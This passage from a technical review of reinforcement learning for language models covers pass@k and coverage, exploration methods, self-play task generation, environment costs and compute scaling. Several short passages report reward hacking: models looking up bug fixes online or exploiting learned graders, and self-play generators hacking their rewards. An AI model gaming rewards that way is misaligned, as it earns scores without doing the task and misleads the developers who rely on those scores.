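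There is much less evidence that RL can supply a missing component. *OMEGA* found accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy, and RL showed the same weakness in the bouncing-ball simulations. The transfer to Countdown that Yuan and colleagues reported required the model to have the basic skills already. Abdulsalam and colleagues add that a model as widely trained as Llama may have learned how to combine steps in general during pre-training. In that case, RL on string functions would have adapted an existing ability to unfamiliar material.

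### Complete solutions and component skills

Qu proposes replacing the question of whether RL creates new abilities with two measurements of the base model, which together define three regimes. Full-solution support measures whether the model produces complete, correct solutions within a practical number of attempts. Primitive coverage measures whether it can carry out each component skill when told which one to use.

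| Regime | Complete solutions | Component skills | Expected effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Present | Mostly higher pass@1 |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Present | New combinations, if some attempts succeed |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | At least one missing | Little until other training supplies what is missing |

A researcher should measure both pass@k and primitive coverage before RL begins. The researcher first collects correct solutions from people, a stronger model or a program, and divides each into steps. The researcher then samples the base model many times to estimate pass@k, and checks some of the successful chains for faulty reasoning. Separate prompts test the model on each step, and the problem's primitive coverage is the lowest success rate among the steps. If a solution needs three steps that the model performs correctly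 99%, 98% and 40% of the time, primitive coverage is 40%.

Another test gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures how often it finishes the rest, written H(t). H(t) − H(0) is how much those steps raise the model's success rate. A large difference suggests that the model has trouble putting the solution together. If a model solves complete problems but fails tests of their supposed components, Qu recommends inspecting its solutions, because the division into steps may be wrong or the model may have memorized answers.

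Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. F turns 47201 into 72014, and G then turns that into 02014. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Three small models received different initial training, then the same GRPO training. The table shows pass@64 on new problems before and after RL.

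| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3.3% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 24.2% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

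After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the test problems. RL then failed to improve the two Qwen models because they never produced a complete solution for it to reinforce. Gemma did improve, because before RL it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

This may explain why Yuan and colleagues succeeded while the experiment in *Select and Improve* failed. Yuan and colleagues' model could already sometimes solve pairs of functions, but chains of three to five calculations may have been too long for the other model to complete even once without worked examples. In Qu's experiment, as few as 100 examples of combined operations were enough to get RL started in all three models, provided they had already learned both F and G.

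The component tests were less reliable than the count of complete solutions. Models that had learned F alone and then seen 300 combined examples used G correctly within some complete solutions, but scored no more than 1% when asked to perform G by itself. Qu therefore does not claim that measuring component skills in addition to full-solution support improves predictions of what RL will do.

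## 2025 to 2026: problems on which every attempt fails

Ordinary training sets contain many problems on which a model never earns a reward. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-Math-17K, a common mathematics training set. The model failed every attempt on more than half of the problems. Some training programs automatically discard such problems because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

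The share of unsolved problems depends heavily on which problems researchers select. Cai and colleagues tested an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,948 problems from the same set, and it solved about 88% of them within 32 attempts and 97% within 256. Some problems also look harder than they are. Qu and colleagues warn that a tight limit on length can cut off solutions that would have been correct. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* that automatic checkers also reject some correct answers to open-ended questions in OmniMath, a collection of olympiad problems.

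For their main experiments, Qu and colleagues collected 256 problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. But when they tested the untrained model on these problems again, it succeeded in 0.57% of attempts on average. A problem with exactly that success rate has a 48% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, so some of the problems were probably in the set only because the model had been unlucky.

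### Adding randomness

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), lists several standard ways to make a model explore more: higher sampling temperatures, entropy bonuses, rewards for novelty, tree search and ordering problems by difficulty. Qu and colleagues tried some of these on their hard problems, and none helped much.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. An entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping that spread wide. A model trained on the hard set with this bonus solved about the same share of problems within eight attempts as one trained with plain RL. Its entropy rose out of control early in training, and it never recovered. Randomness in every token also disturbs the steps the model already gets right, much like the derailment that Go-Explore's designers described.

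Another remedy is to loosen clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move, so that the model can learn more from a rare success. But Qu and colleagues found that this also made entropy climb, without making more problems solvable. They explain that a large step toward an unusual solution weakens the model's usual preferences without properly teaching it the new solution. Its next attempts are then more random, and the effect builds up.

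A different approach is to reward the model for pass@k directly, so that one success among k attempts is enough. The gradient of this objective is

∇[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · ∇p.

For k = 8, the factor in front of ∇p is close to 8 when the model almost never succeeds and 0.06 when it succeeds half the time. The objective therefore gives more weight to harder problems and less to easier ones. But the program estimates ∇p from its samples, and if every sample fails, the estimate is zero however large the factor is. When an attempt succeeds, the objective also gives some credit to the failed attempts sampled with it, which weakens the contrast between right and wrong. In the experiments, raising k made the results steadily worse.

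Rewards for novelty have done no better in at least one test. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) adapted random network distillation, the method that had found new rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, to a model learning to program. The adapted method did worse than plain GRPO. A program with slightly different syntax counts as new but may do exactly what the last one did.

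More selective use of entropy can help when some attempts already succeed. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) keep GRPO's advantages but divide them unevenly among the tokens. They assign most of the credit for a successful rollout to tokens where the model was uncertain, and most of the blame for a failed one to tokens where it was confident. On AIME 2024, this raised the pass@32 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 43.3% to 53.3%, whereas plain GRPO lowered it to 33.3%. However, the method only multiplies existing advantages, so it has no effect on a group whose advantages are all zero.

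### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues tested whether training on easier problems helps a model with harder ones. They mixed the 256 hard problems with 256 that the base model solved in about 30% of attempts. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but leveled off at a lower level than when trained on the hard problems alone. Mixing in still easier problems, with a success rate of about 60%, gave even worse results.

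They attribute this to ray interference, in which tasks that already earn rewards dominate the updates. The term comes from earlier work on training one network for several tasks. For an easy problem with a 30% success rate, 94% of groups of eight rollouts contain both a success and a failure, compared with 0.8% for a hard problem with a 0.1% success rate. The easy problem thus supplies a usable signal more than 100 times as often. Because the model uses the same parameters for both problems, the many updates from the easy one can move it away from what solving the hard one requires.

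Qu and colleagues tested the effect in its simplest form by training the model on just one hard problem and one easy one. With the hard problem alone, the model learned nothing until an attempt happened to succeed, and then it learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem delayed this learning considerably. A closely related easy problem did less harm, although the paper is inconsistent about whether it was better or worse than having no easy problem. The two easy problems were about equally difficult for the base model, so difficulty alone can't explain the difference between their effects.

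Transfer was similarly unreliable in DELTA, which tested practice on two other families of programs and found that only one got learning started. A developer who mixes thousands of mathematics problems has little assurance that practice on the easy ones will teach a model what the hard ones require.

### Starting from a human solution

POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) gives the model the opening of a known solution, such as one written by a person, and instructs it to study the opening and complete the solution. Qu and colleagues first test openings of several lengths and keep the shortest from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then train on equal numbers of hard problems with and without the opening.

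GRPO scores only what the model writes after the human text, and a success reinforces only those tokens, so the model never trains to reproduce the human text. Like Go-Explore, POPE starts from a promising place, but in POPE a person has already found that place.

Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of finding the key idea of a solution, and one chance in 10 of finishing correctly from there. It solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts. If the model is given the idea, 57% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, so GRPO can teach it to finish. If its success rate from that point rises to 80%, it will solve the original problem and receive a reward once in 1,250 attempts, eight times as often as before, even though it is no better at finding the idea.

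That would still leave the key idea hard to find. Qu and colleagues think the model's habit of revisiting earlier steps makes up much of the remaining difference. When a model restates or rechecks the supplied opening, it practices reasoning closer to the original problem. The restated steps are also its own output, so a success reinforces them.

They tested this explanation by instead telling the model to use the opening without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. The model then did better on problems with the opening, but worse on the same problems without it. This result supports their explanation, though the new instruction may also have changed the model's reasoning in other ways.

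The table shows the main results. HMMT is a mathematics tournament that is usually considered harder than AIME.

| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| RL on hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| POPE on hard problems | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| RL with 256 easy problems added | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
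| POPE with 256 easy problems added | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| RL with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| POPE with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |

Plain RL on the hard problems had already raised pass@16 by more than 25 points, so a few lucky successes were enough to produce a large gain. POPE added almost 10 points more, or about 25 problems out of 256. The two competitions are the fairer test, because these were training problems and the model had seen the start of their solutions. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, POPE scored 3.4 points higher than plain RL on HMMT and almost the same on AIME.

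In this method, the human solution supplies the missing idea. Through RL, the model learns to complete that solution and then to solve the problem without help. This extends what the model can do unaided, but it isn't evidence that RL would have produced the idea without the human solution.

Qu and colleagues also describe even harder problems, for which the model lacks the necessary knowledge and may not be able to use the opening at all. They suspect that the model will need to train directly on new material to solve these problems.

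### Human solutions in the model's own words

Training the model on human solutions to these problems, where they exist, can work badly, as the last row of the table shows. After several passes over the solutions, the model had memorized them and its output had lost the variety that RL needs. With less training, it didn't write reliably in either its own style or the human one. Human solutions are often terse and leave out the trial and error that a model writes out as it works.

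Wu and colleagues avoid the difference in style with reference-guided fine-tuning, which shows the model part of a human solution as a hint and has it solve the problem from the beginning in its own way. A program keeps the correct attempts, and the model trains on them before RL starts. STaR had used final answers as hints for a similar purpose.

They tested the hints on all 4,428 OmniMath problems, giving Qwen3-4B-Instruct the first 80% of the sentences in each human solution. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 70.8% of the problems with hints and 68.6% without, a surprisingly small gain given that the hints contained most of a correct solution. It solved 5.9% of the problems only with hints and another 3.6% only without them. Some of the differences in both directions must be due to chance, and some hints may have been confusing.

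The benefit after RL was small as well. The table gives average accuracy, with BeyondAIME as a harder set of 100 problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 46.7% | 30.5% |
| RL, 16 rollouts per problem | 63.2% | 54.3% | 36.1% |
| RL, 64 rollouts per problem | 67.1% | 60.5% | 39.8% |
| Guided fine-tuning, then RL with 64 rollouts | 70.0% | 61.6% | 40.3% |

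Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem helped more on all three tests than the human solutions did. Wu and colleagues also report that RL improved pass@k over a wide range of k, up to 1,024 attempts, even without guided fine-tuning. They suggest that a different base model and more rollouts per problem explain why Yue and colleagues saw the opposite.

Here too, people give the model the missing information before RL begins, so RL mostly makes the new solutions more reliable and extends them to other problems.

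### A few dozen solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues use far fewer solutions and choose them more carefully. Each round of their method starts by giving the current student model 256 attempts at every training problem. They pick some problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and others that it doesn't solve at all. An unnamed teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The student trains briefly on the solutions and then with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

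After three rounds, a student had seen between 60 and 103 teacher solutions. Cai and colleagues applied the method to five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Summed over all models, 538 test problems were unsolved before training, and 226 of them became solvable. The published totals imply that 38 others stopped being solvable.

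This net gain is much larger than chance would produce, but the base scores raise doubts. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, was distilled from a version of R1 known for very long chains of thought. Before training, it solved 15% of MATH500 on the first attempt, compared with 50% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Such a low score suggests that something in the test, such as a length limit or the prompt format, held the model below its actual ability, so part of the improvement might come from adapting to the test. The advantage over plain RLVR also disappeared for Qwen3-8B on two of the three tests.

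It is also unclear what the students learned from the teacher. The teacher had instructions to check its work halfway through, consider another approach and confirm that the argument held together. These habits resemble the ones that had helped Llama learn Countdown, where examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones. A few dozen solutions can't cover the mathematics in the tests, so the students may have gained more from the habits than from the mathematics in the solutions.

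Cai and colleagues don't report results for a student trained on the teacher's solutions without RL. Their experiment therefore shows that a little outside text combined with RL can do what RL alone did not, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Exploring with strategies

Szot and colleagues at Apple use strategy-guided exploration, a method that needs neither a teacher nor known solutions. The model first writes a short strategy and then acts on it. Sampling the strategy at a high temperature and the actions at a lower one makes the model vary its approach more than its execution.

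In one example, the model has to change a file's extension in a phone app, and the correct step is to open a drop-down menu. In ordinary sampling, the model repeatedly tapped slightly different points on the file name. When it wrote varied strategies first, its taps spread over several parts of the screen, and one of them opened the menu.

After a failed attempt, the program sometimes shows the model its old strategy, along with any error messages, and asks it to criticize the strategy and propose another. It does something similar with successful strategies, but when Szot and colleagues removed each kind of reflection in turn, performance fell more without reflection on failed strategies.

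Researchers tested strategy-guided exploration, an RL method, on programming, phone apps, software tools and a simulated household robot. On 606 hard programming tasks, the base model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training with the best competing RL method, the model succeeded on 64% of attempts, compared with 73% after strategy-guided exploration. A single attempt by the model trained with strategy-guided exploration was therefore more likely to solve a task than 2,048 attempts by the base model. This was also true for the household robot, but not for phone apps or software tools.

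These are results on training tasks, but memorization can't account for them, because the model first had to find a working program. The method also did better on new tasks:

| Environment | Base model | GRPO | Strategy-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone apps | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household robot | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Software tools | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

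Of the methods compared here, this one best supports the claim that RL found the solutions, because the strategies come from the model's own knowledge and the environment supplies the rewards and error messages. But the result also depends on how the base model is measured. Szot and colleagues found that sampling strategies at a higher temperature raised the base model's pass@16 before any training, so it could already reach some solutions that ordinary sampling had missed.

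The method needs a model that can already come up with sensible strategies. It helped Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but barely helped one with 600 million, whose score stayed close to zero. The method also makes each step slower, because the model has to write a strategy before it acts.

### What coverage theory adds

All four methods raise the chance of a success before the reward has anything to reinforce, and there is a theoretical reason why they have to. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) showed that, for algorithms that can use the model only by sampling from it, the base model's coverage of good responses sets a lower limit on the computation that exploration requires. A better update rule can't make the first success come sooner, though it can make more of rare successes once they occur.

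*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that pre-training a model to predict the next token also tends to give it good coverage, but that the average loss can be a poor guide to how good that coverage is. Suppose a model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 99%. It will write that exact solution about once in 23,000 attempts. Raising the probability to 99.5% lowers the average loss by only 0.005 per token, but the model then writes the solution about once in 150 attempts, or about 150 times as often.

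Real problems have many correct solutions, so these figures aren't a model's actual success rate. But they may help explain why a modest amount of well-chosen text can make such a difference to later RL.

### Counting successful groups

According to coverage theory, rare successes take many attempts to find, but a developer also needs to know how many successes training needs. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a puzzle world where the researchers could control how rare the right action was.

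In their puzzles, an agent must get past obstacles such as a locked chest, and two tools lie beside each one. The usual tool, a key for instance, works four times out of five. But in 5% of cases the lock has changed, so that the key never works and only the other tool, perhaps a hammer, does. One failure with the key may be bad luck. After two failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

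0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) ≈ 57%.

If only one try is left, the hammer now wins 57% of the time and the key 34%, so the agent should switch.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games each, in which a player tries to get out of a locked room. In some sets of games, the player almost never switched to the hammer in time after the lock changed, so models trained on those sets rarely did either. The researchers then used GRPO to reward each model for getting out. When a model makes a group of attempts at a changed lock, it learns to switch only if at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins.

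The outcome was usually all or nothing. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools for none of the nine obstacles tested. In 53 it learned to switch for all nine, and in only 19 for some of them. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during RL, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general rule from its successes on other obstacles.

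When the switch was rare enough, RL made it even rarer. The models kept earning rewards with the key in ordinary games, and the small probability they had given to the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half. A drop like this would show up as falling pass@k at large k.

The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups containing a win with the new action:

expected successful groups = sum over all groups of 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ,

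where q is the base model's chance of such a win in one attempt at the problem and N is the number of attempts in the group. In 400 runs, about 35 expected groups gave even odds of learning to switch. With 10 groups the chance was about one in ten, and with 80 it was about nine in ten.

A standard run had 102,400 attempts, in 12,800 groups of eight. If the success rate is 1 in 10,000 on every problem, the probability that a group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.9999⁸ ≈ 0.0008, so about 10 groups in the whole run should contain one. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates.

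| Success rate per attempt | Expected successful groups in a standard run | Attempts needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 102 | 35,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 350,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 3.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 35 million |

Larger groups can do worse on the same budget because they limit the number of successful groups. With 256 attempts per group, a run of 102,400 attempts covers only 400 problems. Only about 20 of those have a changed lock, so the run can't produce many more than 20 successful groups. One out of ten such runs learned to switch, compared with nine out of ten with groups of four. Showing each of the 400 problems eight times raised the result for groups of 256 to ten out of ten, but also took eight times as many attempts.

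The formula also predicted the effect of more attempts. None of the runs had learned a switch that appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the training games. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it, compared with a predicted 15.1. Dividing a run into eight fresh starts reduced the success rate from nine in ten to three in ten, because each restart discarded progress that was still too small to notice.

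Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues describe the threshold of 35 as specific to their puzzle world and training recipe. Their models had between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, far fewer than the models in the other experiments. In 910 further runs with different settings, the number of successful groups remained a better predictor than the number of problems or attempts, but a lower learning rate doubled or tripled how many successful groups a run needed. The puzzles also share one simple rule, which may be why a few dozen successes were enough to teach it across all of them. The researchers also tried OLMo-3-7B, a model with ordinary pre-training, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough for RL.

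## 2025 to 2026: where tasks and rewards come from, and whether more of them keeps helping

A reward requires no human text, but it requires a task that the model can sometimes solve and a program that checks whether it succeeded. The first tasks and checks came from textbooks, competitions and software tests. Most other kinds of work have no automatic check, so someone has to build one. To that extent, RL replaces a shortage of text with a shortage of tasks and verifiers.

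### What an environment costs

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build environments. An environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files or simulated applications that determine what each action does. A task adds an instruction and a grader. To teach a model to fix bugs, a developer might give it a copy of a software project and the tools to edit it, tell it to fix a bug, and run the project's tests to grade the result. To teach a model to book travel, a startup might build a working imitation of Airbnb and ask the model to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on certain dates.

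| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a laboratory | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. One copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost of the copy. If a copy costs $300,000 and supports 300 tasks that cost another $1,000 each, the total is $2,000 per task.

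Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it went to copies of applications. Laboratories still spend much more on computing. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026 at around $19 billion.

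Quality seems to be a bigger constraint than money. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug, for example, may look up the solution online or find a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Builders need many rounds of testing to remove such loopholes. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck", and a researcher said it was hard to ensure that contractors don't simply have a language model write the tasks.

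Difficulty also has to match the model. Several people wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, partly because a task with no successes may be impossible. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Unlike text, tasks therefore become less useful for training as models improve.

### Problems written by the model

Self-play solved this problem in Go, because the opponent improved along with the learner. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried something similar with a language model that both writes programming exercises and solves them. Each exercise is built around a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out the missing part:

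- Deduction gives the program and the input, and asks for the output.
- Abduction gives the program and the output, and asks for an input that would produce it.
- Induction gives several inputs and outputs with a short description, and asks for the program.

For example, if the program reverses a list and drops the first item, the input [1, 2, 3] gives [2, 1]. In the deduction and abduction exercises, the proposer writes only the program and the input. Python runs the program to get the output, so the proposer doesn't need to know the answer. Zhao and colleagues discard programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice.

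The model also earns a reward for writing useful exercises. It attempts each one several times in its role as solver, and if s is the share of correct attempts,

proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The formula gives the highest reward to exercises the solver only rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues say it favors moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, an exercise solved once gets a reward of 0.875, and one solved four times gets 0.5.

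Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, go further and do without a program that knows the answer. A challenger and a solver start from the same base model and train in turn. The solver's most common answer to a question serves as the correct one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on this method, gives the challenger's reward as

reward = 1 − 2 · |m − 1/2|,

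where m is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The reward is 1 when half the attempts agree, 0.5 when three quarters do, and 0 when all do.

The table shows Absolute Zero's results with two Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion parameters. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a version of the general model trained with RL on 57,000 mathematics problems.

| Model | Coding average | Mathematics average | Overall |
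|---|---|---|---|
| General base model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General base model after Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coding base model | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coding base model after Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The coding model had the highest overall average of the 7-billion-parameter models compared, although it trained on no exercises written by people. The general model only matched Alibaba's instruction-tuned version and scored below Open-Reasoner-Zero. All the scores come from single attempts, so they don't show whether training let the models solve problems they couldn't have solved before with repeated attempts.

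Absolute Zero's gains also depend heavily on the starting model. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively, but Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2. *R-Zero* reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 on tests of general reasoning.

### How long the gains last

R-Zero, which trains a model on exercises it writes itself, soon stops working, although such a model could in principle keep improving indefinitely. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with R-Zero fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 by the fifth. The paper's own method, which tries to keep the exercises more varied, improved in every round and reached 52.6, but five rounds are too few to show that it would keep improving.

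R-Zero's rewards probably contribute to the decline in two ways. If the solver gives a particular wrong answer in 50% of attempts and the right one in 30%, the challenger receives the highest possible reward and the solver trains toward the wrong answer. A question with two defensible answers can earn the same reward and teach the solver nothing. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) mentions research that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to a problem generator that hacks its reward.

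*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study that concluded more generally that self-play needs control over what enters the training set and a reward based on something outside the model, and that it normally collapses if either is missing. Go meets both conditions because only legal positions can arise and the rules determine the winner. Absolute Zero meets them by using Python, but only for exercises that a short program can express.

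In other cases, the model may run out of suitable tasks. In *RemoteZero* (2026), which applies self-training to geographical questions, gains shrank over six rounds on a fixed dataset but continued when the researchers kept doubling the dataset. They took the additional questions from an existing dataset, so the model still needed outside material. As a compromise, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using a small amount of human guidance to keep self-generated tasks from drifting or becoming too alike.

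### Tasks without a checker

Majority voting works only when answers are short enough to match. Two good essays will almost never be identical, so there is no meaningful majority. For tasks like essay writing, developers can have a language model grade each attempt against a written list of criteria. Programming has a similar problem. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs can pass the tests, but some are better designed than others.

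DeepSeek limited its use of learned graders for R1 because the model tended to exploit them. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver, so the quality of the whole process depends on that judge. Learned graders can improve answers that people have to judge by taste, as they did for R1, but there is much less evidence that they can support the long training runs that have worked in mathematics.

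### What more compute buys

Even with a good supply of tasks, the return on further training could shrink. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how accuracy grows with compute. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

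R is the average share of correct attempts on 1,000 problems held back from the training set, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which training has delivered half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, training has delivered 90% of the gain when compute reaches three times C_mid, and 99% at ten times.

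The ScaleRL recipe combines the training choices that worked best in experiments. In a run that used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

The ceiling depends on the model, the recipe and the set of problems. In one comparison, calculating the model's output scores at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer responses, using larger batches and dropping problems that the model already solved 90% of the time also raised it. A larger model surpassed the smaller one using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Many other choices, such as how to normalize advantages, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. After Khatri and colleagues combined their choices in ScaleRL, undoing any single one made little difference to the ceiling.

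A ceiling of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that RL can never do better on these problems. The curve must level off somewhere, since no success rate can exceed 100%. The ceiling also doesn't help distinguish sharpening from expansion, because it concerns only pass@1. Khatri and colleagues caution that their forecasts were for problems resembling the training set and that generalization beyond it remains an open question, although scores on AIME 2024 also rose.

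### Ord's reading of the companies' charts

Ord gives a less encouraging estimate in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay from October 2025. He compared the two panels of the chart in OpenAI's o1 announcement. Letting the model reason 100 times longer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. In a later chart for o3, the score rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000 times. Ord concludes that it takes about 10,000 times more RL to match the effect of 100 times more reasoning.

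Responses that lengthen during training, as R1-Zero's did, may explain part of the difference. If response length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps.

Ord also estimated that an improvement that used to take 100 times more pre-training compute, the step from one GPT generation to the next, would take a million times more RL compute. The early increases were affordable because RL started from almost nothing. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, ten times more RL raises the total by only about 9%. But if RL already costs as much as pre-training, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, ten times more RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. He expected this to end cheap progress through RL, leaving longer reasoning as the main way to turn compute into better results.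 Longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how much can be inferred from these charts, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and there are few data points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO for the same proportional increase in compute. Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly a factor of five to ten each year, so long reasoning may not stay expensive.

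The article also says that RL makes it possible to complete some tasks that the earlier model couldn't complete with any amount of extra reasoning, such as many of METR's long tasks. That would be expansion in the sense used here, but the article gives no pass@k comparison to support it.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether an S-curve or a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis predicts later results. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and continued training to step 350. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, a model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while one also trained on code began to level off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and much less so for coding and planning.

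Ord's long-range estimate is therefore uncertain in both directions, because a straight line may bend later and a better training recipe may raise the whole curve. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate change predictably with compute. That should help developers use their compute well, but it doesn't show how many suitable tasks they need.

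### Tasks that nobody can repeat

All these experiments assume that a model can attempt a task as often as necessary. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that a task must therefore be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of the model can practice it in parallel from the same starting point.

In GRPO, for example, a situation that occurs only once produces a group with a single member, whose advantage is always zero. An algorithm with a separately trained baseline can learn from single attempts, but it still needs many of them to tell good decisions from luck.

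Patel's main example is computer use, where a model operates ordinary websites and applications. He says progress has been slow compared with coding, even though it is usually easy to check whether an order went through. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practicing on its checkout page. Developers therefore have to build imitations, and a laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many of these are too buggy to be useful. Patel expects rapid progress once models can build accurate imitations themselves. He also mentions other causes of the slow progress, including a shortage of good visual data in pre-training, so computer use alone doesn't prove his point.

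Running a business is a harder case because it may take years to find out whether a company succeeds, and nobody can rerun those years with one decision changed. Patel says much the same about winning court cases and elections.

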